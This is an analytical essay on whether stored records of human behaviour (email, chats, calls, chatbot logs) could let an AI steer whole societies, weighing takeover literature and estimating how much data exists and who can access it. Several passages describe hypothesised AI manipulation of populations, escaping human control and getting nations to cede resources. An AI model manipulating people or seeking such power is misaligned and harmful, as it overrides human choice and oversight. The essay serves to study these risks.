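# Archives of human behaviour and AI influence over societies: what messages, calls and research papers would let an AI learn

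## The argument and its terms

Work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) has long included the worry that an AI system, or the people in charge of one, could gain power by influencing others, without using weapons. One version of this argument starts from the records people now leave of much of what they say and do, such as emails, chat messages, posts, phone calls, purchases and searches. Social scientists have added decades of surveys and experiments on what people believe and what changes their minds. According to the argument, an AI that could read all this material could learn enough about people to influence whole societies.

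Writers usually compress the argument into a sentence or two. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

1. Devices, companies and institutions record much of human behaviour.
2. A capable AI, or whoever runs it, could read those records.
3. The AI could learn from the records to predict people.
4. Predicting people would let the AI change what they do.
5. Changing individuals would let it steer populations.

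The conclusion is that a capable AI, or whoever runs it, could use records of human behaviour to steer whole societies.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). At 90 per cent each, the figure is about 59 per cent. If any premise is false, the records would not give an AI influence over societies in the way the argument describes, but an AI might still steer societies by some other means.

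Some of the premises concern storage and access, and investigators can largely settle these by checking whether the records exist and who can open them. Sceptics of persuasion and sceptics of social prediction mostly object to the premises about human beings, which are that predicting people's behaviour gives influence over them and that influence over individuals adds up to influence over a population.

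### What "precondition" could mean

It is natural to call the archive of human behaviour a precondition for AI influence over societies. The word is ambiguous, though, and someone who uses it might mean any of these claims:

- The records are *necessary*: no AI could steer a society without them.
- The records are *sufficient*: a capable AI that had them would need nothing further.
- The condition is *already met*: the records exist today, in a form that an AI could use.

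A petrol car illustrates the difference between a condition that is necessary, one that is sufficient and one that is currently met. The car will not run without petrol, so petrol is necessary. A full tank does not move a car with a flat battery, so petrol is not sufficient. Whether there is petrol in the tank this morning is a separate question, which the driver answers by reading the gauge. Likewise, showing that the archive exists and that an AI would need it does not show that the danger has arrived, because the archive may not be sufficient.

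The claim that an AI needs records of human behaviour to influence a society has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is plainly true but not very interesting, since today's language models learn from text that people wrote and could not exist without it. The strong form is that an AI needs records of the particular people it is to influence, including their private messages and calls. A single clear case of an AI influencing a population whose records it did not have would refute the strong form.

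Sufficiency is even harder to defend, because the five premises assume that the AI has a way to influence people, which no archive supplies. An AI that could forecast everyone's behaviour but could neither speak to people nor act on their surroundings would change nothing. The premises also leave out opposition from other governments, parties, companies and AI systems, which may be pushing the same population in other directions.

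Behavioural records may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI influence and still matter a good deal. Fertiliser, for example, isn't necessary for crops to grow and can't make them grow on bare rock, but it raises the yield. If the records are like that, the useful question is how much influence they add.

### Manipulation in the literature on catastrophic risk

The older writing mostly assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be skilled at manipulation, without discussing what it would have learned the skill from. The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and encourage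 the courses of action it wanted. The others are strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* restates much of this list, including the manipulation of human psychology, as the "standard" argument.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that outdid any single propagandist or advertising agency would not yet qualify. Greater intelligence might not bring a machine to that level. The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's. Applied to manipulation,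 the objection would be that an AI could understand people far better than any human does yet gain only slightly more influence over them.

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) argues that an AI needs only certain "crucial capabilities" to be dangerous, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. How much of a capability it needs depends on its surroundings. The threat from a biological weapon, for example, depends on the world's defences against it. The same is presumably true of manipulation, where the defences would include a varied press and people with reason to distrust the speaker. Sotala also observes that someone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI that persuaded one such person to do so would have caused a catastrophe without steering any population,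 so the five-premise argument covers only part of the danger from manipulation.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), ties manipulation to whole nations most directly. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, agriculture and industry included, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. They name several classes of capability that might make an AI prepotent, such as outdoing the world's scientists and engineers together, or copying itself and consuming resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. The most relevant class here is "social acumen", the ability to "socially manipulate human nations to suddenly or gradually cede control of their resources". They regard any of these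 abilities as a possible "minimum viable" existential risk, meaning that it might suffice without general superintelligence.

Critch and Krueger offer one historical case to show that social acumen is possible in principle. They write that the Holocaust came about in large part through the highly influential language of one man at a time of geopolitical unrest. The case supports this modest claim, because words from a single source helped to turn a nation towards catastrophe, but it does not show how likely an AI is to do the same. Hitler also had a party, a police force and eventually a state, so his influence did not depend on language alone.

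The passage does not mention data, and its example fits poorly with the idea that an archive is necessary. Hitler, in the 1930s, had no store of private messages from millions of citizens to learn from. A defender of the archive argument could reply that he had spent a lifetime among the people he addressed, and that an AI, which has had no such life, would need the records as a substitute. That reply is reasonable, but it supports only a need for some record of human life and leaves open whether the AI must have the private files of the people it addresses.

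### Writers who argue from the records

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, come closer to the five premises. They expect that AIs which become better at "predicting and nudging" behaviour will become better at manipulating people. Nudging is already a way of influencing someone, so part of this is true by definition, but it leaves open what prediction contributes by itself. They also say that an AI could be more persuasive if it drew on information gathered by befriending a user or by gaining access to the user's email account or personal files. They count "big data", data centres and computing power among the things AIs need to work effectively, and note that few actors hold them, which makes the archive a source of unequal power as well as of knowledge.

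In *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* (2023), the forum author trevor makes the necessity claim outright for today's systems of psychological research. In *What worries me about AI*, the AI researcher François Chollet says that the data that platforms collect could in theory yield very accurate psychological profiles.

The clearest statement of the whole argument is the more recent *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes about governments that might use AI to seize or keep power. On surveillance, Amodei suggests that a powerful AI could break into most computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. It could then list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who had never openly said so. On propaganda, Amodei imagines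 a personal AI agent that comes to know someone over years and uses that knowledge "to shape all of your opinions".

Surveillance and the personal agent influence people through different mechanisms. A government that finds its critics early and arrests them changes what a population does without changing anybody's mind. It needs accurate records and police, but no skill at persuasion. The personal agent works by changing beliefs, and it can start without an archive because it builds its own record during the conversation. Surveillance depends much more on the archive.

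Amodei's essay offers little evidence for the persuasive route. It cites "AI psychosis", where people's grip on reality appears to loosen in long exchanges with a chatbot, and "AI girlfriends". Both suggest that conversation with current models can affect some people strongly, but neither depends on access to the person's stored messages, and neither is much evidence of how a typical person would respond. Amodei writes that far stronger models could probably brainwash "many (most?) people", and is rightly unsure about "most". One objection is that societies might find ways to immunise people against propaganda. Amodei replies that only those with comparably powerful AI could do so, but the essay offers no test of this forecast.

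Amodei names a more specific channel of influence, daily contact with users. He lists AI companies, a group that includes Anthropic, among the actors to worry about because some of them have this contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

Companies and regulators have begun to treat manipulation as a risk to assess. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Google added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework, for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lists it as one of three areas of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European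 Union's code of practice for AI providers includes harmful manipulation among four risks that providers must always examine. Google's definition concerns what a model can do to people, whatever the model learned it from, so it would cover a model that manipulated strangers as well as one with access to people's email.

### Modelling, predicting, persuading and steering

Much of the disagreement over the archive argument comes from confusing four activities with one another. The example of a café owner and a regular customer shows how they differ.

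*Modelling* is forming a picture of how someone behaves, as when a café owner gets a fair idea of a customer's habits over some months. *Predicting* is using that picture to say what the person will do next, such as order a flat white at about eight o'clock. *Persuading* is changing what one person thinks or does by communicating with them, as when the owner gets the customer to try tea. *Steering*, or social steering, is moving the beliefs or behaviour of a population towards a chosen outcome, reliably and on purpose. To do this, the owner would have to turn the whole town from coffee to tea and keep it there while the other cafés went on selling coffee.

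The owner may predict the customer's flat white nearly every time and still have no idea how to sell that customer tea. The habit that makes the order easy to predict may also make it hard to change. The owner will not learn much about the town from getting one customer to switch, since customers talk to one another and competitors respond.

### Records, models and experiments

A *behavioural record* is any stored trace of what people said or did, including messages, posts, recordings, clicks, locations, survey answers and the results of experiments. *Metadata* is data about a communication other than its content. A phone bill that lists a twelve-minute call to a clinic at midnight is metadata, and it can be revealing even though nobody recorded the conversation.

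Language models read text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email is about 400 tokens. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text, much as a phone keyboard suggests "home" after "on my way". *Post-training* then adapts the pretrained model to a task or a manner of answering. A *behaviour model* is one that developers have trained or adapted to predict what people will answer, choose or do, such as which subscribers will cancel next month.

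*Personalisation* means fitting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient, as when a shop sends a customer a birthday discount. A *reward model* scores possible outputs. For example, it might rank ten drafts of a charity appeal by how much each is likely to shift a reader's opinion.

The remaining terms concern cause and effect. Suppose library borrowers who signed up for text reminders return their books on time more often than other borrowers. The library's records of this are *observational data*, records of what happened when nobody assigned the conditions at random. They do not show that the reminders work, because careful people may be more likely to sign up. The library could test the reminders with a *randomised experiment*, tossing a coin for each borrower and sending reminders only to those who get heads. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before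 the reminders are sent. The *treatment effect* is the difference that the reminders make. If 80 per cent of the reminded borrowers return their books on time and 74 per cent of the others do, the estimated effect is 6 *percentage points* (pp), the unit for differences on a scale from 0 to 100.

In symbols, let $Y_i(1)$ be what borrower $i$ does with a reminder and $Y_i(0)$ what the same borrower does without one. The effect on that borrower is

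$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

Nobody sees both outcomes for the same borrower, with the reminder and without it, because the borrower either gets the reminder or does not. A randomised experiment can estimate the average difference between them across a group. A large observational dataset can give excellent predictions of who returns books late and still give the wrong answer about what reminders do. Critch and Krueger note the same difficulty in research on how the internet and other media affect people's health, much of which is observational, making it hard to draw clear policy advice from it.

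Most of the world's messages, calls and clicks are observational data. Experiments on persuasion are more like one that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, in which researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a baseline without AI or to one of two forms of AI steering, and then measured their attitudes again. Comparing the groups gives the treatment effect of the AI. To isolate what stored records contribute, an experimenter would also give the AI the person's file in a randomly chosen half of the conversations.

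## How much human behaviour is recorded

The first premise, that devices, companies and institutions record much of human behaviour, is hard to assess mainly because "much" depends on the comparison. The archive is far larger than anything an AI company has used to train a model, but it holds only a small part of what people say and do.

A 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon estimated how much text exists, to find out whether developers of language models would run out of it. For each kind of text, the author multiplied public figures, such as the number of posts a day and the words in an average post, and converted words to tokens at 0.75 words per token. The author wanted to get the order of magnitude right, so an error of 30 or 40 per cent in any one estimate hardly matters.

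| Kind of record | Inputs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stored email | 11 billion a day, 50 words each, five years kept | 1,200 trillion |
| Stored instant messages | 100 billion a day, 5.85 words each, 75% stored, three years kept | 650 trillion |
| Facebook posts | 6 trillion posts, 17.5 words each | 140 trillion |
| Weibo posts | about as many as Twitter's, 38 words each | 38 trillion |
| Books | 180 million titles, 90,000 words each | 21 trillion |
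| Twitter/X posts | 375 million a day, 6 words each, ten years | 11 trillion |
| Speech in YouTube videos | a quarter of 14.7 billion videos, about ten minutes each | 7 trillion |
| Academic articles | 180 million, 4,500 words each | 1 trillion |

For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Email and instant messages make up about nine-tenths of the total in the table, so most of the written record is private correspondence. The entire academic literature, including social science, makes up about 0.05 per cent, though someone studying people may learn as much from a page of experimental results as from many pages of chat.

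### The arithmetic for messages

The estimate for instant messages starts with Meta's 2023 statement that its apps handled over 140 billion messages a day. It adds about 45 billion for WeChat, 8 billion for Apple's iMessage and 4 to 5 billion for Snapchat, then halves the total of roughly 200 billion because Meta did not say whether it was counting messages sent or received. A message to a group of thirty people would count once as sent but thirty times as received. If Meta meant messages sent, its 3.5 billion users would each be sending 40 a day, which the post's author thought was too many.

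That leaves 100 billion messages sent a day. The rest is multiplication:

$$100 \text{ billion} \times 5.85 \text{ words} \times 0.75 \times 1{,}095 \text{ days} \approx 480 \text{ trillion words}.$$

In this line, 0.75 is the share of messages that companies store. Dividing by the number of words per token, also 0.75, gives about 640 trillion tokens, which the post rounds to 650 trillion.

The last two inputs, the share of messages stored and the years they are kept, are the weakest because both are guesses. If companies store half of all messages for one year, the estimate is about 140 trillion tokens. If they store 90 per cent for five years, and the halving is skipped, it is about 2,560 trillion, eighteen times as much. Neither set of assumptions is unreasonable. The average length of 5.85 words comes from one study of WhatsApp, and people may well write longer or shorter messages elsewhere.

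Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has made another estimate. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about public text, but an appendix to the full paper also covers messages. It starts from 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps in 2020, at 5.66 words each, and arrives at 165 trillion tokens a year and a total stock of over 1,000 trillion. However, the appendix converts 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens by multiplying by 0.8 instead of dividing, which would give about 7. The corrected flow is about 258 trillion tokens a year, close to the 285 trillion that the blog's inputs imply.

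The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both start from Meta's message counts and take message length from studies of WhatsApp. If group chats inflate Meta's figures, the Epoch estimate is too high, because it does not halve those figures. Both estimates are also a few years old. Meta's reported volume rose from 100 billion messages a day in 2020 to over 140 billion in 2023, and if it has kept rising, today's stock is larger than either estimate.

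The blog post's figures imply about 5.5 billion internet users, with around 250,000 words of stored messages and email for each. That is about the length of three books, or what a person says aloud in about 16 days at the post's figure of 16,000 words a day.

### Email, posts and the public web

The figure for email is less certain than the one for messages. It starts from a widely repeated figure of 350 billion emails a day, whose origin the author could not clearly trace. Between 50 and 85 per cent of these are spam. If 85 per cent are, 52.5 billion should remain, but the post gives 45 billion. The author then removed three-quarters of the remainder, because an email with several recipients is counted several times. Correcting the arithmetic raises the stock from 1,200 trillion tokens to about 1,600 trillion, which is well within the uncertainty. Assuming 50 per cent spam instead of 85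 raises it to about 5,300 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of emails are unique and about 50 words long, and estimated 625 trillion tokens for a single year, two and a half times the blog's rate. The two sources agree on little about stored email except that it is probably a larger body of text than stored messages.

The blog's estimate for Facebook, 140 trillion tokens, is close to the Epoch paper's 100 trillion partly by luck. The blog assumes 0.9 posts per user per day, or about 27 a month, which its author says seems high. The Epoch paper assumes one post and five comments a month. It makes up most of the difference by assuming longer posts and by counting comments, which the blog leaves out.

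Private messages and email hold between three and four times as much raw text as the pages that search engines list, which hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a wide interval. They would be about six times as large as Epoch's headline estimate of the public human text usable for training, which is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The first comparison is fairer because neither side has been filtered. For the headline estimate, Villalobos and colleagues kept only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, discarding the rest as too poor to train on, and then scaled up what remained because developers can train on the same text several times.

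Text that is of little use for training a general model may still reveal a lot about its writer. "Running late again, don't tell Mum" would teach a model very little English, but a stranger could learn something about a family from it. The number of tokens in the private archive is therefore a poor guide to its value for influencing people, and an estimate based on it could be too high or too low.

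### Speech and phone calls

People speak about a hundred words for every private word they write. Educating Silicon estimates that people speak about 115 trillion words a day, assuming that 90 per cent of the world's 8.1 billion people are old enough to talk and that each speaks 16,000 words. The calculation compares this with the roughly 1.1 trillion words a day that people write in messages and email. The post says that about 1 per cent of speech is recorded, "mostly in the form of emails and instant messages", but these are separate writing, not records of speech.

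Published recordings capture much less than 1 per cent of what people say. The usable speech in all public YouTube videos comes to 5.2 trillion words, about as many as the world speaks in 65 minutes. TikTok users upload about 70 billion videos a year, but on the post's assumptions these contain only about 3 billion spoken words a day. Private recordings, such as voice notes and meeting transcripts, would add to the total, but the post does not estimate them.

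Phone calls pass through equipment that could record them. The post estimates that there are 13.5 billion calls a day, based on sources its author admits are not great, and gives their average length as 1.8 minutes. To allow for hold time and spam, it counts one minute of talk per call at 140 words a minute. That gives 1.9 trillion words a day, about three times the flow of instant messages. The post counts calls as adding nothing to the stock because, to the author's knowledge, only state agencies have kept the content of calls on a large scale.

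Phone companies keep call metadata because they need the phone numbers, time and length of each call to route and bill it. At 13.5 billion calls a day, a complete log would gain nearly 5 trillion entries a year. So for most people there is a fairly good record of whom they called and for how long, but no record of what they said.

Most past phone calls were never recorded, so an AI cannot learn from them, whatever access its operators obtain. Storage is no longer a serious reason for future calls to go unrecorded, though law, custom and the difficulty of intercepting them may be. Transcribed into plain text, a day of the world's calls would take up roughly 10 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

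### Records that are not words

Counting tokens leaves out most of the data that devices collect. At roughly four bytes per token, the stored messages and email in the table total about 7,400 terabytes. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Reinsel and colleagues that the world creates, captures or copies 33 billion terabytes of data in a year, over four million times as much. Although a good deal of that is presumably duplicates, films and machine data unrelated to anyone's behaviour, words are still a tiny part of the total.

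The more relevant part is the traces people leave without composing anything. A phone that logs its position every five minutes produces about 105,000 points a year, and a watch that takes a pulse once a minute produces 525,600 readings. Card payments show what someone spent and where, and a video app can record that a viewer watched eleven seconds of a clip, left, and came back to it that night. Web searches fall in between, since people type them but seldom think of them as statements. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* puts Google's 2025 volume at about 5 trillion searches, or 14 billion a day.

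Behavioural logs include people who write or post little. On TikTok, a quarter of users post 98 per cent of the videos, so an archive of posts contains almost nothing about the other three-quarters. A log of what users watched, and for how long, would include them.

Images are harder to measure. Villalobos and colleagues assume that people take about two trillion photographs a year, and they count each as about 30 tokens, a compromise between estimates that differ a hundredfold. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and the same researchers calculate that if all of these recorded continuously for a year, they would produce around a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Most cameras are off most of the time, or overwrite what they film. How much is recorded therefore depends mostly on what people choose to keep, and that choice could change quickly.

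### Conversations with chatbots

The newest large body of records is what people type and say to AI systems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on OpenAI's logs, that users on consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many.

Kantrowitz's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* reports that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026, up from about 700 million in July 2025. If each user still sent as many messages as in mid-2025, the total would now be about 4.5 billion a day. It may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

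According to Kantrowitz, OpenAI puts its volume of search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's, which would be some 2.8 billion a day on Google's 2025 figure. In mid-2025 only about 24 per cent of ChatGPT messages were requests for information. If that share still held, the total would be higher still, at nearly 12 billion messages a day. More probably, searches now make up a larger share of messages, or OpenAI's comparison is generous. The company has not explained how it made the comparison, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

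Other chatbots add to the total. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports about a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini and over a billion for Meta AI, though a service's monthly count is usually higher than its weekly one. Some of what is now recorded was, until recently, only spoken. Kantrowitz reports 250 million weekly users of ChatGPT's voice features, which include dictation.

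Chatbot messages are still far fewer than the 100 billion instant messages that people send one another each day, but their content may matter more than their number. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations to find out what people talk about with chatbots. Software removed personal details and a language model sorted one message from each conversation into categories, so no researcher read any of them. About 73 per cent of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with paid work. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up over three-quarters of use. Only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

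Many people discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, even though that last figure is small. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that, of the survey respondents who described their use of ChatGPT, 47.0 per cent had asked it for advice on health and wellness, 35.3 per cent had discussed their personal finances and 26.7 per cent had used it for mental health support. The survey counts people rather than messages, so someone who asks for forty recipes and mentions one panic attack adds very little to the personal share of messages, but the panic attack is still in the log. OpenAI also classifies questions about health as practical guidance, which leaves them out of that share. Even so, 1.9 per cent of 2,627 million is about 50 million messages a day.

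People also disclose personal information in ordinary requests. A separate paper with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, conversations that attach a personal disclosure to a concrete request grew to a fifth or more of use. For example, someone might mention that they have just lost their job when asking for help with a letter to a landlord. The true share could be higher, because donors are volunteers and people with more to hide probably donate less. Each donor left behind an average of about 160 conversations.

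*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. Besides the text, it gives the time, language, country and state of each conversation, along with a scrambled form of the user's internet address. Chatbot logs bear more directly on influence than email archives do because they contain both the chatbot's messages and the person's replies, and so record attempts to inform or advise someone together with the responses. The data are still only observational.

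### What the records leave out

The largest gap in the record is face-to-face interaction. Nobody records most of the 115 trillion words people speak each day, or the glances, silences and tones of voice that go with them. A good deal of persuasion also happens face to face, between friends, in families and at work. An archive might show that a woman changed her vote and that she had lunch with her sister the week before, but it would very rarely include what they said to each other.

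Many people are missing from the record because they are not online. Villalobos and colleagues put the share of humanity online at just over 60 per cent, which leaves out up to three billion people. The share online has been rising, and someone who never goes online may still appear in a relative's photographs or a phone company's logs. Estimates of how the record divides between languages vary widely. English accounts for about 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, while two other surveys of the web put its share at 58.8 per cent and about 20 per cent. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that their methods may be biased towards the English-speaking world or the West, in which case their estimates could be missing the places where internet use has grown fastest.

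Among people who are online, the young and the talkative are overrepresented in the records. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all ChatGPT messages from adults, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Their sample excluded children, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, anyone not logged in, and deleted conversations, which may well have been more revealing. Different services also attract different people. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026. Someone who relied on that service to learn about humanity would overestimate how much time people spend on such tasks.

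Records also decay. Estimates of the share of web links that break each year range from 2 to 16 per cent. Over ten years, the low rate would leave about 82 per cent of links working and the high rate about 17 per cent. Some pages survive at other addresses, so the real loss is smaller, but the record of old public behaviour is much patchier than that of recent behaviour.

People no longer write all of the text that appears under their names. Bots account for an estimated quarter of tweets. About two-thirds of the writing requests in the OpenAI study asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied, and others asked for emails and personal messages from scratch. A condolence note that a chatbot polished still shows that the sender wanted to send one, but it is worse evidence of how the sender thinks or talks. Anyone who built a behaviour model from recent messages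 would partly be modelling chatbots.

Even a perfect record of behaviour would omit motives. A supermarket's till can show that a customer stopped buying wine in March. The reason might be pregnancy, a doctor's warning, debt, or a cheaper shop nearer home, and someone who wanted to influence that customer would need to know which. Other records could help, such as a search about pregnancy the week before, and this is the best argument that records are worth more combined than separate. But people often do not know their own reasons, and in those cases no device could record them.

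People behave differently when they expect an audience. A 2025 study by Zao-Sanders, based on posts and articles collected by hand from sites such as Reddit and Quora, concluded that therapy and companionship were the leading use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues, using OpenAI's logs, found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Part of the gap comes from method, since the two studies cover different products and define their categories differently. But much of it is probably because people are more inclined to post about finding comfort in a chatbot than about using one to fix a spreadsheet.

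Private logs are less staged than public posts, though people also perform for chatbots, employers and lovers. These logs can also contradict what the same people say elsewhere. Many respondents to the privacy survey had discussed their health and money with ChatGPT, although respondents had clear reservations about how private chatbots are. A model trained only on their survey answers or only on their chats would miss this conflict between their concerns and their behaviour.

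## Who can read the records

Whether an AI could read all these records depends on whose AI it is and where each record is stored. Suppose two sisters discuss their father's illness on WhatsApp, and one of them then writes to the hospital from a Gmail account. The chat is stored on their two phones, and WhatsApp delivered it but cannot read it. The email is stored on Google's servers, where Google's software can read it. A thief who unlocks the phone of the sister who sent the email can read both. Anthropic can read either one only if a sister pastes the text into its chatbot or connects her account to it.

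An organisation can obtain a record by collecting it where the law allows, buying it, getting it from the person with their consent, or stealing it. The options differ for AI developers, platforms, states and AI systems acting on their own, and encryption narrows them for all four.

### What encryption hides

Email normally travels in scrambled form, but the provider unscrambles it on arrival and keeps a copy that it can read. With end-to-end encryption, the provider has no readable copy. In simplified form, each phone creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The sender's phone scrambles the message using the recipient's published key, and only the private key on the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, and neither can a court or a hacker who obtains the company's copy.

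WhatsApp, Messenger and Apple's iMessage encrypt personal chats end to end by default. Meta's apps and iMessage account for about three-quarters of the raw message count in the Educating Silicon estimate. Some messages on Meta's apps are not encrypted this way, but a large part of the world's stored chat is probably on phones, where the companies that carried it cannot read it. WeChat, which accounts for most of the remaining quarter, does not encrypt chats end to end.

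Encryption leaves most of the metadata exposed. To deliver a message, a company must know the recipient's account, and it usually also learns the time, the size of the message and the sender's internet address, which gives a rough location. If someone messages a hospice every evening for a month and then stops, the company could infer from the metadata alone that a patient they were close to has probably died.

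Encryption also does not protect messages at either end of the conversation. The phone has to show the text to its owner, so any software with permission to read the screen or the stored messages can read it too. A cloud backup may be readable even when the original message was not, and the recipient can always forward a screenshot.

### What AI developers train on

OpenAI develops its models using public information on the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the public part can include forum discussions, blogs and posts. The company says it does not intentionally collect from the dark web or from sources it knows to be behind paywalls, and it says it filters out sites that aggregate personal information. This filter matters because a people-search site that lists someone's addresses,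 relatives and former jobs would be useful to anyone trying to influence that person. Without such sites, a model learns much more about people in general than about any private individual.

Data protection law restricts this collection less than one might expect. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and consent is only one of several. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests", which lets a company process people's data without asking them, as long as their rights do not outweigh the company's reasons. People can object, but only if they know their data is being used. The GDPR is stricter about reusing data for a new purpose and about sensitive subjects such as health and political opinions, so it would hinder a company that openly built persuasion profiles more than one that trains a general model.

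Chatbot developers get users' conversations by consent, but mostly this means only that users have left a setting unchanged. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and that it does not train on business customers' data by default. If a user who has opted out presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may still train on that whole conversation. Anthropic used to leave ordinary consumer chats out of training. In August 2025 it announced new terms that let consumers choose whether to allow training on their chats, and it extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who do. A company's current training policy is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with the same records in five years.

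AI companies have separate rules for email and files that users connect to a chatbot, and these rules differ in their exceptions. OpenAI does not train its general models directly on data from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account, except for text that the user pastes in, conversations sent as feedback, and anything that ChatGPT includes in its response. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* similarly rules out training directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Google Photos library. But Google does train on activity in its Gemini chatbot, including data from connected apps, if a setting called Keep Activity is on. For its Muse assistant, Meta excludes from training any interaction that contains private messages, according to its *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). So if a user with training switched on asks for a summary of an email from a doctor, OpenAI or Google might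 train on the summary, but Meta should not. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies keep these promises.

All these policies concern training, but an AI can also read a document during a conversation and use it in a reply without learning anything lasting from it. For influencing a particular person, reading a record at the right moment is probably more useful than training on it, because a single email among trillions of tokens of training text has little effect on a model. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to use information from connected Google apps in this way, and it may do so to personalise its answers if the user has turned on memory. A company could therefore keep all its promises about training while its AI reads users' mail.

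### What platforms hold and what brokers sell

A platform can lawfully read most of what its own users do on it, such as what they post, watch, search for and buy, but it lacks the records other companies hold. Google has one person's searches and email, Meta has her Instagram habits, Amazon has her shopping, and her bank and phone company have the rest. These firms compete and seldom have reason to share their records.

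OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01 per cent of all data. The remainder, over 180 billion terabytes, belongs to eight billion people, more than 360 million companies and hundreds of thousands of government organisations. The estimate suits the purpose of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using private data without exposing it, and most of the bytes counted are probably films and machine data. Still, the number of separate owners is an obstacle that more computing power would not remove.

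Data brokers gather information from phone apps, loyalty schemes and public registers, and sell it to whoever pays. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against one broker, Gravy Analytics, which had claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion mobile devices. Researchers at Duke University reported in 2023 that they had bought records on members of the US armed forces for as little as 12 cents each. Brokers mainly sell locations, purchases, contact details and guesses about people's interests. They do not usually sell what people wrote to one another, so a buyer could learn that someone visits a clinic every Tuesday but not what that person is afraid of.

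### What states can reach

States can use every route. They can order companies to hand over records or buy them from brokers. A report that the US Director of National Intelligence declassified in June 2023 acknowledged that American agencies buy such data, and that the data on sale covers nearly everyone. States' intelligence services also collect records abroad, using methods that would count as theft if anyone else used them.

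The best-documented case of a state recording a whole population's conversations is MYSTIC, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani described it in the *Washington Post* in March 2014, using documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The NSA began the programme in 2009, and by 2011 it was recording every telephone call in one foreign country. The system kept each call for 30 days, so an analyst who became interested in someone could listen to that person's calls from the previous month. In May 2014 the Intercept reported that the NSA was recording and storing nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and in one other country, which the Intercept did not name.

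Analysts listened to less than 1 per cent of the calls because there were too many for people to hear. Software that transcribes and summarises speech removes that limit. The Bahamas has about 400,000 people. If they make calls at the world average rate, and each call contains a minute of talk, a month's recordings would hold about 20 million calls, or 3.7 billion tokens of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about four thousand times as much. The MYSTIC documents are over a decade old and don't show what the NSA does now, but processing the text of all of a small country's phone calls has since become an ordinary computing job.

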